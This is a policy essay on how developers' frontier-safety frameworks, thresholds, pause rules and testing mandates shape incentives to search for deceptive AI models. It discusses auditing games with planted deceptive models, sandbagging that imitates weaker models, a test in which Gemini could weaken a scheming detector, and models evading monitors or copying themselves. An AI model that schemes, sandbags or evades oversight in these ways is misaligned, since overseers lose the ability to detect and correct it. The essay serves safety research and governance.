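In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google defined a critical level, Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, for models with enough stealth and awareness that, without further safeguards, Google could not rule out their "significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind (2025) described levels of this type as warnings that a model was starting to think deceptively.

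Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published in April 2026, uses almost the same wording to define a less serious level. This new "tracked" level covers significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches the tracked level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk. An unacceptable result can delay release or high-risk internal use, but not further development. The framework has no counterpart to the old Level 2, which covered models that could undermine control even while people monitored their reasoning.

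Google made this change two months after Gemini 3.1 Pro's advance in awareness. The new level sounds milder than the old ones but may be stricter in practice, because reaching it has a consequence. Google had called the old levels exploratory and had not tied them to explicit criteria for accepting risk, so a model could have reached one without any defined consequence.

The wording is still a problem. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI team member, calls the definition "notably vague" and complains that it is unclear which evaluations would decide whether it is met. Google admits that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. "Cannot rule out" can be a very strict standard, as it was for OpenAI's Astra, but a developer that wants to avoid a finding can rule things out on thin evidence.

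Developers have good reason to leave room for judgment, because a model may do something alarming that no numerical threshold covers. They could keep that flexibility and still make the threshold testable by publishing a few hypothetical sets of results in advance and stating which would meet it. If none of the alarming results would meet the threshold, readers would learn this before any dispute over a real model.

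Google's framework also allows it to update an alert threshold that a model has reached, if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This can be sensible, because an alarm that goes off too early wastes people's time and they learn to ignore it, but Google itself decides whether those conditions are met.

The Gemini 3 Pro report shows how hard it is to judge such changes from outside. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google at first couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level, but later concluded that it hadn't. Google also revised its framework to focus more on expected real-world harm, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert under the revised version. Google kept its safeguards in place anyway, which makes it less likely that the company revised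 the framework to save itself trouble.

In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges and did set off the alert. Google then tried the model on 13 harder challenges. It completed none, which helped Google conclude that it was below the critical level. The harder challenges were more realistic, since each required a whole attack instead of a single step, and Google DeepMind had begun developing them because it expected the old set to become too easy. Google also counted two challenges that the model had solved by an unintended shortcut, which made the model look more dangerous. Still, a developer that responds to every high score with a harder test can always find one that its model fails. To prevent this, the developer should decide what score on the new test would count as reaching the critical level before running it.

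Anthropic changed a threshold more drastically in February 2026, in the same revision that dropped its pause commitment. Williams and Freund compare the old and new versions:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold (AI R&D-4) | The model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | None |
| Higher threshold (AI R&D-5) | The model could dramatically accelerate progress | The model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
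| What the first threshold requires | An "affirmative case" explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Pursuing the relevant goals on Anthropic's safety roadmap |

The two-years-in-one measure in the new test already defined the higher of Anthropic's old thresholds, so the change in effect removed the lower threshold and the commitment to write an affirmative case. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" at the remaining threshold, and its Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis.

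The gap between the two thresholds could be large. Suppose a model instantly did 30% of the work in AI research, while the other 70% took as long as before. Research would then go about 1.4 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.7). To double the pace, the model would have to do half the work. A company could therefore automate a junior researcher's whole job and still be below the new threshold.

The new threshold may be a better measure of the danger, since faster progress gives everyone less time to prepare, while replacing junior staff might not be dangerous. But the threshold is harder to test before release. An evaluator can give a model a junior researcher's tasks and see whether it can do them, whereas a change in the pace of research might take months to show up. One of Google's critical levels is an extreme case. It applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, so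 no model can reach it until the acceleration has happened. Google's alert thresholds are meant to give earlier warning.

A developer that changes a threshold for good reasons can easily show that it isn't hiding anything by reporting whether each of its next few models would have crossed the old threshold as well as the new one. This would take little work, since the developer already has the old tests, and readers could see whether the change had affected any decision.

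### How an honest test can favor the developer

A developer can benefit from choosing the test without lying or hiding a result. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow explained why in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), an economic theory paper. Their main example is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report whatever the investigation finds to a judge. Even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, the prosecutor can get far more convictions than the facts justify.

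The same thing can happen with an AI regulator. Suppose a regulator will pause a model only if it thinks the model is more likely than not to be scheming, and it starts out thinking the chance is 60%. Without a test, it pauses every model. The developer can choose any test but has to publish the result.

The developer's best choice is a test that passes every safe model and two thirds of the scheming ones. If 40 of 100 models are safe and 60 are scheming, the test passes all 40 safe models and 40 of the scheming ones. The regulator knows this, so it puts the chance that a passing model is scheming at exactly 50%. It pauses a model only if scheming is more likely than not, so it allows the release. If the test passed any more of the scheming models, that chance would rise above 50% and the regulator would pause everything again.

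| Test | Models released | Released models that scheme | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 60% |
| The developer's best test | 80% | Half | 60% |
| A perfect test | 40% | None | 100% |

The regulator gains nothing from the developer's test. Without the test, the regulator pauses all 100 models and is right about the 60 that scheme. With it, the regulator correctly pauses 20 scheming models and correctly releases 40 safe ones, so it is again right about 60. But the developer now releases 80 models instead of none, without misleading anyone about any result.

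If the regulator starts out more suspicious, the developer has to offer a better test. When the regulator initially sees a 60% chance that the model is scheming, the test that best serves the developer catches a third of scheming models. If the regulator started at 90%, the test would have to catch eight ninths of them for a pass to bring the chance down to 50%.

If the regulator starts out believing there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, it will allow the release without a test. A test can then only hurt the developer, so the developer prefers not to run one. An evaluation that cannot fire is just as safe for the developer and looks better than no test. This case is closer to the real situation, since no regulator currently requires AI companies to prove that their models aren't scheming before releasing them. A regulator could change the developer's choice by acting on a smaller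 risk. If it started at 20% but would pause any model with more than a 5% chance of scheming, the best test for the developer would have to catch about 79% of scheming models. Whether a regulator should demand that much depends on who ought to bear the burden of proof.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's model assumes that the developer chooses the test before it knows the result and can't quietly try several. A developer that can discard bad results has an even greater advantage. The model also assumes that the regulator knows how many scheming AIs the test would miss. In practice, regulators rarely know this and may mistake a weak test for a strong one.

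### Testing the test

The best way to find out how often an evaluation misses deception is to try it on models that are known to deceive. Researchers can train such planted models deliberately, much as airport security staff send fake weapons through the scanners to see whether the screeners notice. A good trial has four steps:

1. A separate team trains several models to deceive in different ways, and prepares normal models that look the same from the outside.
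2. The team mixes them together and gives them to the testers without revealing which are planted, or how many.
3. The testers run the evaluation that they would use on a real model, with the same time and tools, and give a verdict on each one.
4. The separate team compares the verdicts with its own list and publishes both the detections and the false alarms.

Testers who know that half the models are planted will look harder than usual. Ideally, the planted models would arrive unannounced among the testers' ordinary work, so that the trial measured their usual effort.

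Suppose the testers catch 12 of 20 planted models. The best estimate of the detection rate is 60%, but with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. To see how reassuring a clean result would be, take p and d as before (the chance of scheming and the detection rate) and let f be the share of normal models that the testers wrongly flag. After a clean result, the chance of scheming is

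p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If p is 5% and there are no false alarms, the results are:

| Detection rate | Chance of scheming after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 36% | 3.3% |
| 60% | 2.1% |
| 81% | 1.0% |

If an evaluation's detection rate is 10%, a clean result is almost no evidence against scheming, even though the developer can truthfully announce that its model passed. At 60%, a clean result cuts the estimated chance of scheming by more than half. When the detection rate is uncertain, the chance of scheming after a clean result could be anywhere from 1% to more than 3%. Catching 60 of 100 planted models would narrow the interval for the detection rate to between about 50% and 70%.

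The false alarm rate determines how much a positive result means. If the testers also flag one of 20 normal models, the rate is about 5%, and a real model they flag has a 39% chance of scheming. If they flag five of the 20, the chance is only 11%. A trial that reports only detections would give a perfect score to a tester who flagged every model. It also leaves out the false alarm rate, which a developer facing a pause will certainly ask about.

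### What auditing exercises have found

Several groups have run exercises like this, usually called auditing games. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden aim. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the aim. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and didn't find it.

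This shows that skilled people with good access can uncover a hidden aim, but three successes out of four is consistent with a true success rate between about 19% and 99%. The exercise also used only one planted model, and the teams knew it was an exercise.

Anthropic later had AI agents audit the same model. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts and that pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. A developer that replaced expert teams with a single agent could therefore lose most of its ability to detect this kind of deception and still report that it had audited the model.

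The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether investigators could detect models that underperform on purpose. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Reading the models' answers didn't work because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Training was more effective, and a single correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore the hidden ability. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so treating every improvement as proof of sandbagging would have caused false alarms.

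A developer arguing that its model is incapable of scheming could run the same check by training the model on the tests it failed and seeing whether its scores rise sharply.

The largest collection of planted models is probably *AuditBench* (2026), which contains 56 models with 14 types of hidden behavior, such as secret political loyalties. The models don't admit to these behaviors when asked. The researchers gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and compared how often it succeeded. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help the investigator, so a developer has to measure the detection rate of its whole procedure rather than assume that adding a promising technique will improve it.

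### Whether planted deception resembles the natural kind

A detection rate measured on models with planted behaviors applies to a real model only if its behavior is hidden in a similar way. *AuditBench* gives some reason to doubt that the rate carries over, because the way researchers planted a behavior affected how easy it was to find. Models that learned a behavior from invented documents were easier to catch than models that learned it from examples of the behavior, and further training against confession made models harder to catch. If the detection rate varies this much between planting methods, it could be quite different for deception that nobody planted.

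Deception that researchers deliberately train into a model may be easier to find than deception that arises on its own. Researchers usually train it in quickly, near the end of the model's development, and it tends to concern one narrow subject. Deception that developed over a long period of ordinary training might be more closely connected to the model's other behavior. A model that became deceptive this way might also wait for a rare opportunity to deceive, while researchers need their model to deceive often enough to confirm that the training worked.

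But a naturally deceptive model could also be easier to catch than a planted one. Researchers often train planted models specifically not to confess, while a naturally deceptive model may have had no practice at resisting investigators. It may also write its plans in its chain of thought, as models caught cheating in training have often done.

An easier way to plant deception is to write it into the model's instructions. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, researchers simulated misaligned models by giving Gemini a hidden goal, such as securing legal personhood for language models. In one test, they asked the model to review changes to a computer program. The changes included an upgrade to a system for detecting scheming, which gave the model an opportunity to weaken that system. A developer could produce hundreds of planted cases this way without training any new models, provided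 that the testers couldn't see the instructions. But a model that follows a written instruction to pursue a secret goal may behave quite differently from one that acquired such a goal in training.

Developers could also keep copies of models that misbehaved without anyone intending it, such as the one in Google's training accident that stopped mentioning its shortcuts, and include them when testing an evaluation. Their misbehavior is more natural than anything researchers plant. But because somebody has already caught all of these models, they may be easier to detect than the ones that matter most.

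Since nobody knows how large these differences are, a developer should use several planting methods and report the detection rate for each. If testers catch 90% of the models planted one way and 20% of those planted another way, the average of 55% would hide how often they miss the second kind. A cautious reader would use the 20% rate, and a clean result would then lower a 5% suspicion of deception only to about 4%. An outsider should choose the planting methods, because the developer could pick easy ones. Even a poor result on planted models is useful, because if testers miss deception that researchers planted on purpose, there is little reason to trust their clean result on a real model.

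## Choosing what a finding sets off

An evaluation that reliably catches planted deception doesn't protect anyone if the developer has a good reason not to run it. Whoever writes a pause rule can weaken that reason by changing what follows from a finding. In the base example, the developer loses $55 million by searching, mostly because a finding triggers a $2 billion pause. The rule could instead require something cheaper than a pause, or stop the work until the developer has shown that the work is safe. It could also make competitors stop, or slow development regardless of what the tests find.

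### A smaller response

If a finding costs the developer $0.3 billion instead of $2 billion, the developer's loss from searching shrinks from $55 million to $4 million. Its staff's desire to know the answer could easily outweigh a loss that small. Society's gain from the search rises a little, from $530 million to $581 million, because the same protection costs less.

This assumes that the smaller response prevents as much harm as the pause would have. Let e be the share of the harm that it averts. Since the developer still suffers the rest, the two gains become

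developer's gain = p·d·(e·L − K) − c

society's gain = p·d·(e·H − K) − c

| Response to a finding | Harm averted | Developer's gain from searching | Society's gain if the developer searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn pause | 100% | −$55m | +$530m |
| $0.3bn response | 100% | −$4m | +$581m |
| $0.3bn response | 50% | −$11.5m | +$281m |
| $0.3bn response | 10% | −$17.5m | +$41m |

If someone can make the developer search properly, the full pause is better for society unless the cheaper response averts at least 92% of the harm. But if the full pause leads the developer not to search at all, society gains nothing from it, and even the response in the last row is better. The right size of response therefore depends on how much control the rule-maker has over the search.

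A response can also be too weak to make searching worthwhile for the developer, which also suffers from the harm the response fails to prevent. In this example, if the response averted less than two thirds of the harm, searching would leave the developer worse off even if the response cost nothing.

When the finding is deception, several cheap responses would probably avert much less harm than a pause would. Extra monitoring does little if the model can evade the monitors, and a scheming model would try to. Delaying the public release doesn't prevent harm from a model that the developer's staff already use to write code. Retraining might only teach the model to hide its deception better. Withdrawing the model and moving everyone back to its predecessor looks more promising. It costs far less than halting all training, and it removes the source of the harm, as long as the predecessor is honest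 and the withdrawn model hasn't already copied itself or tampered with anything.

The response to a finding could follow the stages of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different safeguards for each stage: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse at scale after release. A rule could require the developer to move a model back one stage when testers find deception. The developer would then lose least from a finding made early, when few people depend on the model, and researchers could keep studying it in isolation.

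Steps can create a new reason to stop looking, though. If an ambiguous sign of scheming costs the developer $0.1 billion and confirmation costs another $1.9 billion, a developer that has seen the sign will be reluctant to investigate it. Whoever writes the rule can avoid this by putting most of the burden on the first step and letting further testing lift it, much as OpenAI did with Astra. This makes false alarms more expensive, and there may be many of them with deception.

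A model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives some theoretical support to responses that stop short of a pause. In the model, a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving enough computing power from customers to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% under full-speed development to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

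This is less comforting than it sounds, because a 51% chance of catastrophe is still dreadful. The regulator in Gan's model limits how long any capability may be delayed, which excludes a long pause from the comparison. The model also assumes that more safety research reliably reduces the danger, but a developer that has just caught its AI deceiving people may not know which research would help.

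### Making the developer show that it is safe

Under the rules discussed so far, a developer that doesn't look for evidence that would trigger a pause can carry on. A rule could instead require work to stop unless the developer presents adequate evidence that continuing is safe. A developer that didn't look would then have to stop, just as it would after a bad finding.

OpenAI moved towards this on September 28, 2026, while its most capable models were still paused. Its guidelines would require safety documents before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways as their abilities grow.

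Tying the documents to continued training catches problems before release, including in models the public may never see. It also lets people, at least those who read the document, see when a developer hasn't looked for such problems. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as a "defensible" argument, which implies that someone is allowed to challenge it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that companies set up processes for reviewing safety cases as well as writing them, and that governments consider using them to judge whether companies comply with future regulation.

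The base example shows how much the change does for the amount of searching, and how little it does for the quality. Assume that a developer without evidence must stop, at a cost of $2 billion, and that any search that finds nothing counts as adequate evidence:

| What the developer does | Its expected loss | Everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on without searching, which the rule forbids | $25m | $1,000m |
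| Stops without searching | $2,000m | $2,000m |
| Runs a $10m search that catches 60% of scheming | $80m | $470m |
| Runs a $1m search that catches 5% of scheming | $30m | $956m |

Under this rule, every developer would search, but the weak search is $50 million cheaper for the developer than the thorough one and leaves society almost as badly off as no search. Developers that used to avoid evidence would now collect reassuring evidence, and only a demanding standard of proof can stop this.

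That standard is hard to set. A strict one could amount to a ban, because tests that find no problems are such weak evidence that a model is honest. If the standard is loose, a developer can meet it with a long document and a poor search. A developer's argument can also be sincere but wrong, as was OpenAI's assumption before the September pause that its model couldn't reach the internet.

Some people who favor slowing AI down think safety cases are the wrong tool for now. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group argues that disputed judgment calls about blocking a model seem unavoidable given the state of the science. The group still wants governments to be able to block models, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh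 the public's interests against their own.

I would still put the burden of proof on the developer, because a rule that rewards ignorance concedes too much. But the developer should also report how often its search detects problems deliberately planted in models, or the results of some other test of the search, and someone other than the developer has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

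### Stopping together

Much of the cost of a pause comes from competitors who keep going. Suppose $0.5 billion of the $2 billion is the cost of the delay itself and $1.5 billion is business lost to other developers. If all developers had to stop at the same time, the developer's loss from searching would fall from $55 million to $10 million, without weakening the pause.

In late 2026 this became part of a public argument about whether a company should stop alone. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticized a strategy he called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause, but objects to people who campaign mainly or only for companies to stop by themselves. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a reply in which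 Alexander says he would most like a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and failing that, a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment.

The dispute is about what to do if both fail. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, describes Alexander's fallback in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026). Under this plan, the more careful companies would build powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible, then use their lead to make it safe and release it at the last moment. Buterin objects that in practice this is just acceleration. A deception trigger would also work very badly under this plan, because the plan depends on keeping a lead and a finding would use it up.

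Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a better version, in which a company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, on terms that suit how its teams work. The company moves the affected staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and it resumes training if competitors don't pause too.

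All of these features lower K, because the company keeps its staff, can keep selling its existing models, and doesn't have to stay stopped while everyone else moves ahead. But a company that defines its own pause can choose one that barely disrupts its work. A rule that adopted Irving's flexibility would need to fix the essentials in advance, such as which training runs stop and for at least how long.

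Irving also disputes the idea that a conditional deal, in which a company promises to pause if others do, must be easier to get than a lone pause. A company that makes such a promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors' behavior and intentions, which companies don't usually do. I think this is his best point, and it applies to rules about deception as well. A company could escape a shared pause by declining to find that its competitors had kept their side, so the condition meant to make pausing easier to accept also gives the company another finding to avoid. Irving's own version doesn't avoid the problem entirely, since the company must eventually judge whether anyone has followed, but it will already have paused by then.

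The case against stopping alone is still strong. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) argues that companies can take expensive precautions only while they lead their competitors. If the leaders paused, others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. A shared pause has the same weakness if an important developer stays outside it. An earlier dialogue, Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, acknowledges that China might refuse to join, or agree and then cheat.

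The pause in that dialogue covers only the training of new models, so people could go on using existing ones. Developers would give up much less in a shared pause of this kind, and it is sensible when the worry is about future models. It would be a mistake if the finding were that a model already in use is scheming, because the deceptive model would stay in use while everyone stopped training new ones.

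A shared pause also causes losses that the developer's calculation leaves out. When one company stops, its customers can usually go elsewhere, but they can't if every company has stopped. If four developers each lose $0.5 billion, the pause costs $2 billion in total, even though it ruins none of them. Three of them would lose that money because of a finding about someone else's model, so they would have good reason to dispute the evidence. Withdrawing the model is enough if only one model is bad, so a shared response makes most sense when the finding points to a problem with a training method they all use.

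OpenAI now calls for joint action by the leading companies, along with government measures that change their incentives (*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each of a series of shared thresholds. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI hasn't said where the thresholds would be or what would count as passing.

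### Triggers that need no search for deception

Another way around the problem is to choose a trigger that a developer can hardly avoid measuring. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested one in November 2026: pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before:

loss = −(average of ln q)

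where q is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that gave 50% every time would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave 60% would have a loss of 0.51. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 2 and about 1.67 in these two cases. Lower is better for both.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Pachocki under which developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. Developers already measure loss because they need it for their research, so they couldn't realistically avoid knowing it. The limits would apply to both honest and scheming models, so a developer couldn't avoid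 them by skipping a test for deception.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.1 below the latest model's loss would have been four and a half years away at the old pace, but OpenAI would reach it in under eight months at the new one. Such limits could therefore take effect soon. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact.

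Loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likes it as a research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss could have allowed nearly all the progress between those two models.

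In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had already made a similar complaint about laws that assume progress comes from ever larger pretraining runs, even though companies were turning to models that reason for longer before answering.

For deception in particular, a loss limit might even make things worse. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it can reward cheating that the grader misses. If a company responded to the limit by doing much more of it, the resulting model could be nominally less capable but more prone to deceive.

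Developers could also manipulate a model's measured perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it stays on the permitted side of any limit. An auditor would notice this trick at once but would find it harder to judge subtler ones, such as changing how the model splits up text or switching to a different training objective. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

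Larsen and colleagues still think loss is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it is at least a concrete number. They worry more that, while companies waited, researchers could keep discovering better training methods without using them. A company that later broke the limit, or persuaded others to relax it, could then catch up very quickly. Someone could also steal the unused methods. They support the proposal anyway, if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary delay is worth having and companies could improve the standard later.

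I agree that it is worth having, but as a limit on capability, because a model's loss is not evidence of whether it deceives. The proposal also brings back the old incentive. If a developer may cross the limit once people can monitor its models well enough, it gains from a test that makes the monitoring look good.

### Delays that no finding sets off

Anthropic tried a different approach in November 2026, nine months after it dropped its commitment to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He wrote that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but thinks companies must slow down.

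Nobody at Anthropic could have avoided this delay by testing less, so it gave nobody a reason to test less. It may even have made searching more attractive. If a developer can repair whatever it finds during a fixed pause, a finding adds nothing to the cost of the pause. In the base example, the developer would gain $5 million by searching. This works only if the end date is fixed. "At least six weeks" leaves open what happens in January, and if a bad result would prolong the delay, Anthropic again has something to lose by searching.

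K. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the announcement. This is a little evidence that investors didn't regard the delay as a disaster. But Amodei announced several other things in the same essay, and a planned delay that makes a company look responsible is very different from an open-ended one that follows the discovery of a deceptive model.

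Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The effect was small mainly because Anthropic stopped one large training run but continued the rest of its research, so it could keep finding better methods and apply them in January.

The estimate measures only time. Amodei said the purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of good work on those could matter more than the three days. A commenter under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Whether this helped will depend on what they find and fix, which outsiders can't yet judge.

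A delay that ignores the evidence can also be very wasteful. In the base example, pausing every model would cost $2 billion per model and prevent at most $1 billion of expected harm (5% × $20 billion), so society would lose at least $1 billion. Society gains $530 million when the developer searches thoroughly and pauses only after a finding. Pausing every model would break even if the chance of scheming were 10%, assuming the developer used the time to find and fix the problem. If it restarted with the same deceptive model, the pause would only delay the harm.

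Larger restrictions of this kind could give much more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies cap the share of their computing power going to capability research and that independent auditors check how they use it. In their illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the freed computing power goes to customers. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (when AI begins to improve itself very rapidly) by about a year.

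Customers would get more computing under this plan, so a company could recover some of the cost through sales. But the company would have a reason to label capability research as something else, and auditors would have to distinguish that research from other work. Larsen and Dean also think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to set more durable limits. A developer under the cap could still build a scheming model, though more slowly, and would still have to look for the deception before anyone could act on it.

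## Setting a minimum amount of testing

Even if a developer faces a milder response to bad findings, or a cap on its research, it can still choose to search less thoroughly. A minimum testing rule limits that choice by requiring a certain amount of effort whatever the developer expects to find. In the base example, a law requiring the developer to search would leave society $530 million better off, and the developer would pause only if it found something.

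Requiring a minimum amount of testing also makes avoidance easier to prove, because an investigator only has to show that nobody ran a required test. When testing is optional, the investigator has to work out whether a manager dropped a test to save money or to avoid bad news.

### What a rule can require

A rule could fix any of six quantities:

| What the rule fixes | How easily an outsider can check it | How a developer could comply in form only |
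|---|---|---|
| Staff and computing budget | Easily, from payroll and usage records | Spend the budget on repeating familiar tests |
| Calendar time | Very easily, from two dates | Leave the model idle until the time is up |
| Number and variety of situations | The number easily; the variety only by reading them | Change the names and places in a few old scenarios |
| Elicitation methods | With some effort, by repeating part of the work | Use every method on the list, briefly and badly |
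| Versions tested | Easily for versions the developer has registered | Leave the worrying version off the register |
| Detection rate on planted models | With difficulty, since someone must build and hide the models | Practice on the same kind of planted model beforehand |

A minimum testing period is the easiest requirement to check, but it gives the weakest guarantee that the testing was thorough. A minimum number of test situations isn't much better by itself, since a developer could use a language model to turn 30 scenarios into 3,000 near-copies in an afternoon.

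All of these except the detection rate are inputs, and rules about inputs encourage developers to meet the requirement without testing effectively. Suppose a rule requires $50 million of testing. In the earlier example, five different $10 million rounds reached a detection rate of 99%. A developer could instead run the first round five times and stay close to 60%. It would still comply and would be less likely to have to pause.

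Requiring a detection rate avoids this problem because developers can use whatever methods work. But a small trial can't measure that rate well. If the rule requires 95% confidence that testers catch more than 60% of planted models, they would have to catch at least 17 out of 20. A team that catches 80% in the long run would fail that trial 59% of the time. With 100 planted models, the pass mark would be 69, and the same team would almost always pass.

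Testers could also flag every doubtful planted model in the trial, then give the company's real model the benefit of the doubt. To prevent this, the rule should limit false alarms in the trial and require testers to write down in advance what counts as deception, then apply the same standard to the real model.

Even a large, fair trial measures only how well testers find deception that was planted in models, which may be easier to find than deception that arises naturally. It therefore makes sense to require both a trial and a minimum amount of testing. Setting a minimum for testing time, the number of model versions tested and the variety of tests gives some protection if the planted deception was too easy to find. The trial is still needed because it exposes a developer that filled the required weeks with useless tests.

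### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU has written down an unusually detailed set of testing duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set them out in a chapter on safety and security for companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks, and one of these is loss of control, which can arise from deception. They must test a model to these standards before putting it on the market:

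| Subject | What the Code asks for |
|---|---|
| Elicitation | State-of-the-art methods that minimize the risks of missing something and of the model deceiving its testers |
| Effort to match | At least the elicitation skill of the relevant misusers, and the tools the model's users are expected to have |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyze the tests, with at least 20 business days "appropriate" for most |
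| Resources | Adequate staff, engineering support and computing, including for long runs and repeats |
| Access | Where appropriate, the model's internals, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards |
| Testers | Technical skill combined with knowledge of the risk, such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience |

The elicitation standard is demanding and rises as methods improve. But "state of the art" is hard to apply to scheming because researchers still disagree about which tests are any good. The Code also describes most quantities only as "adequate" or "appropriate". It gives even the 20 business days as an example of suitable time, not as a strict minimum.

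Outside evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access, time and resources. The Code allows two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The second is for a company that searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, but couldn't appoint anyone qualified. That company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

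To qualify as similarly safe, a model must score no higher than the older model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. This stops a company from using the exception for a big advance in capability. There must also be "no known differences" in the model's tendencies that could foreseeably increase the risk. A company could meet this condition by not checking whether its new model is more deceptive. The Code requires a safety margin for missing information, which helps, but it would be better to require evidence that the tendencies are similar.

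In practice, outside testers have had less than 20 business days. miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR's 10 business days with Mythos 5.1 were half of the Code's figure. These comparisons suggest that the example in the Code has not become the norm, but they don't prove a breach, since companies may disclose only some of the time they gave testers.

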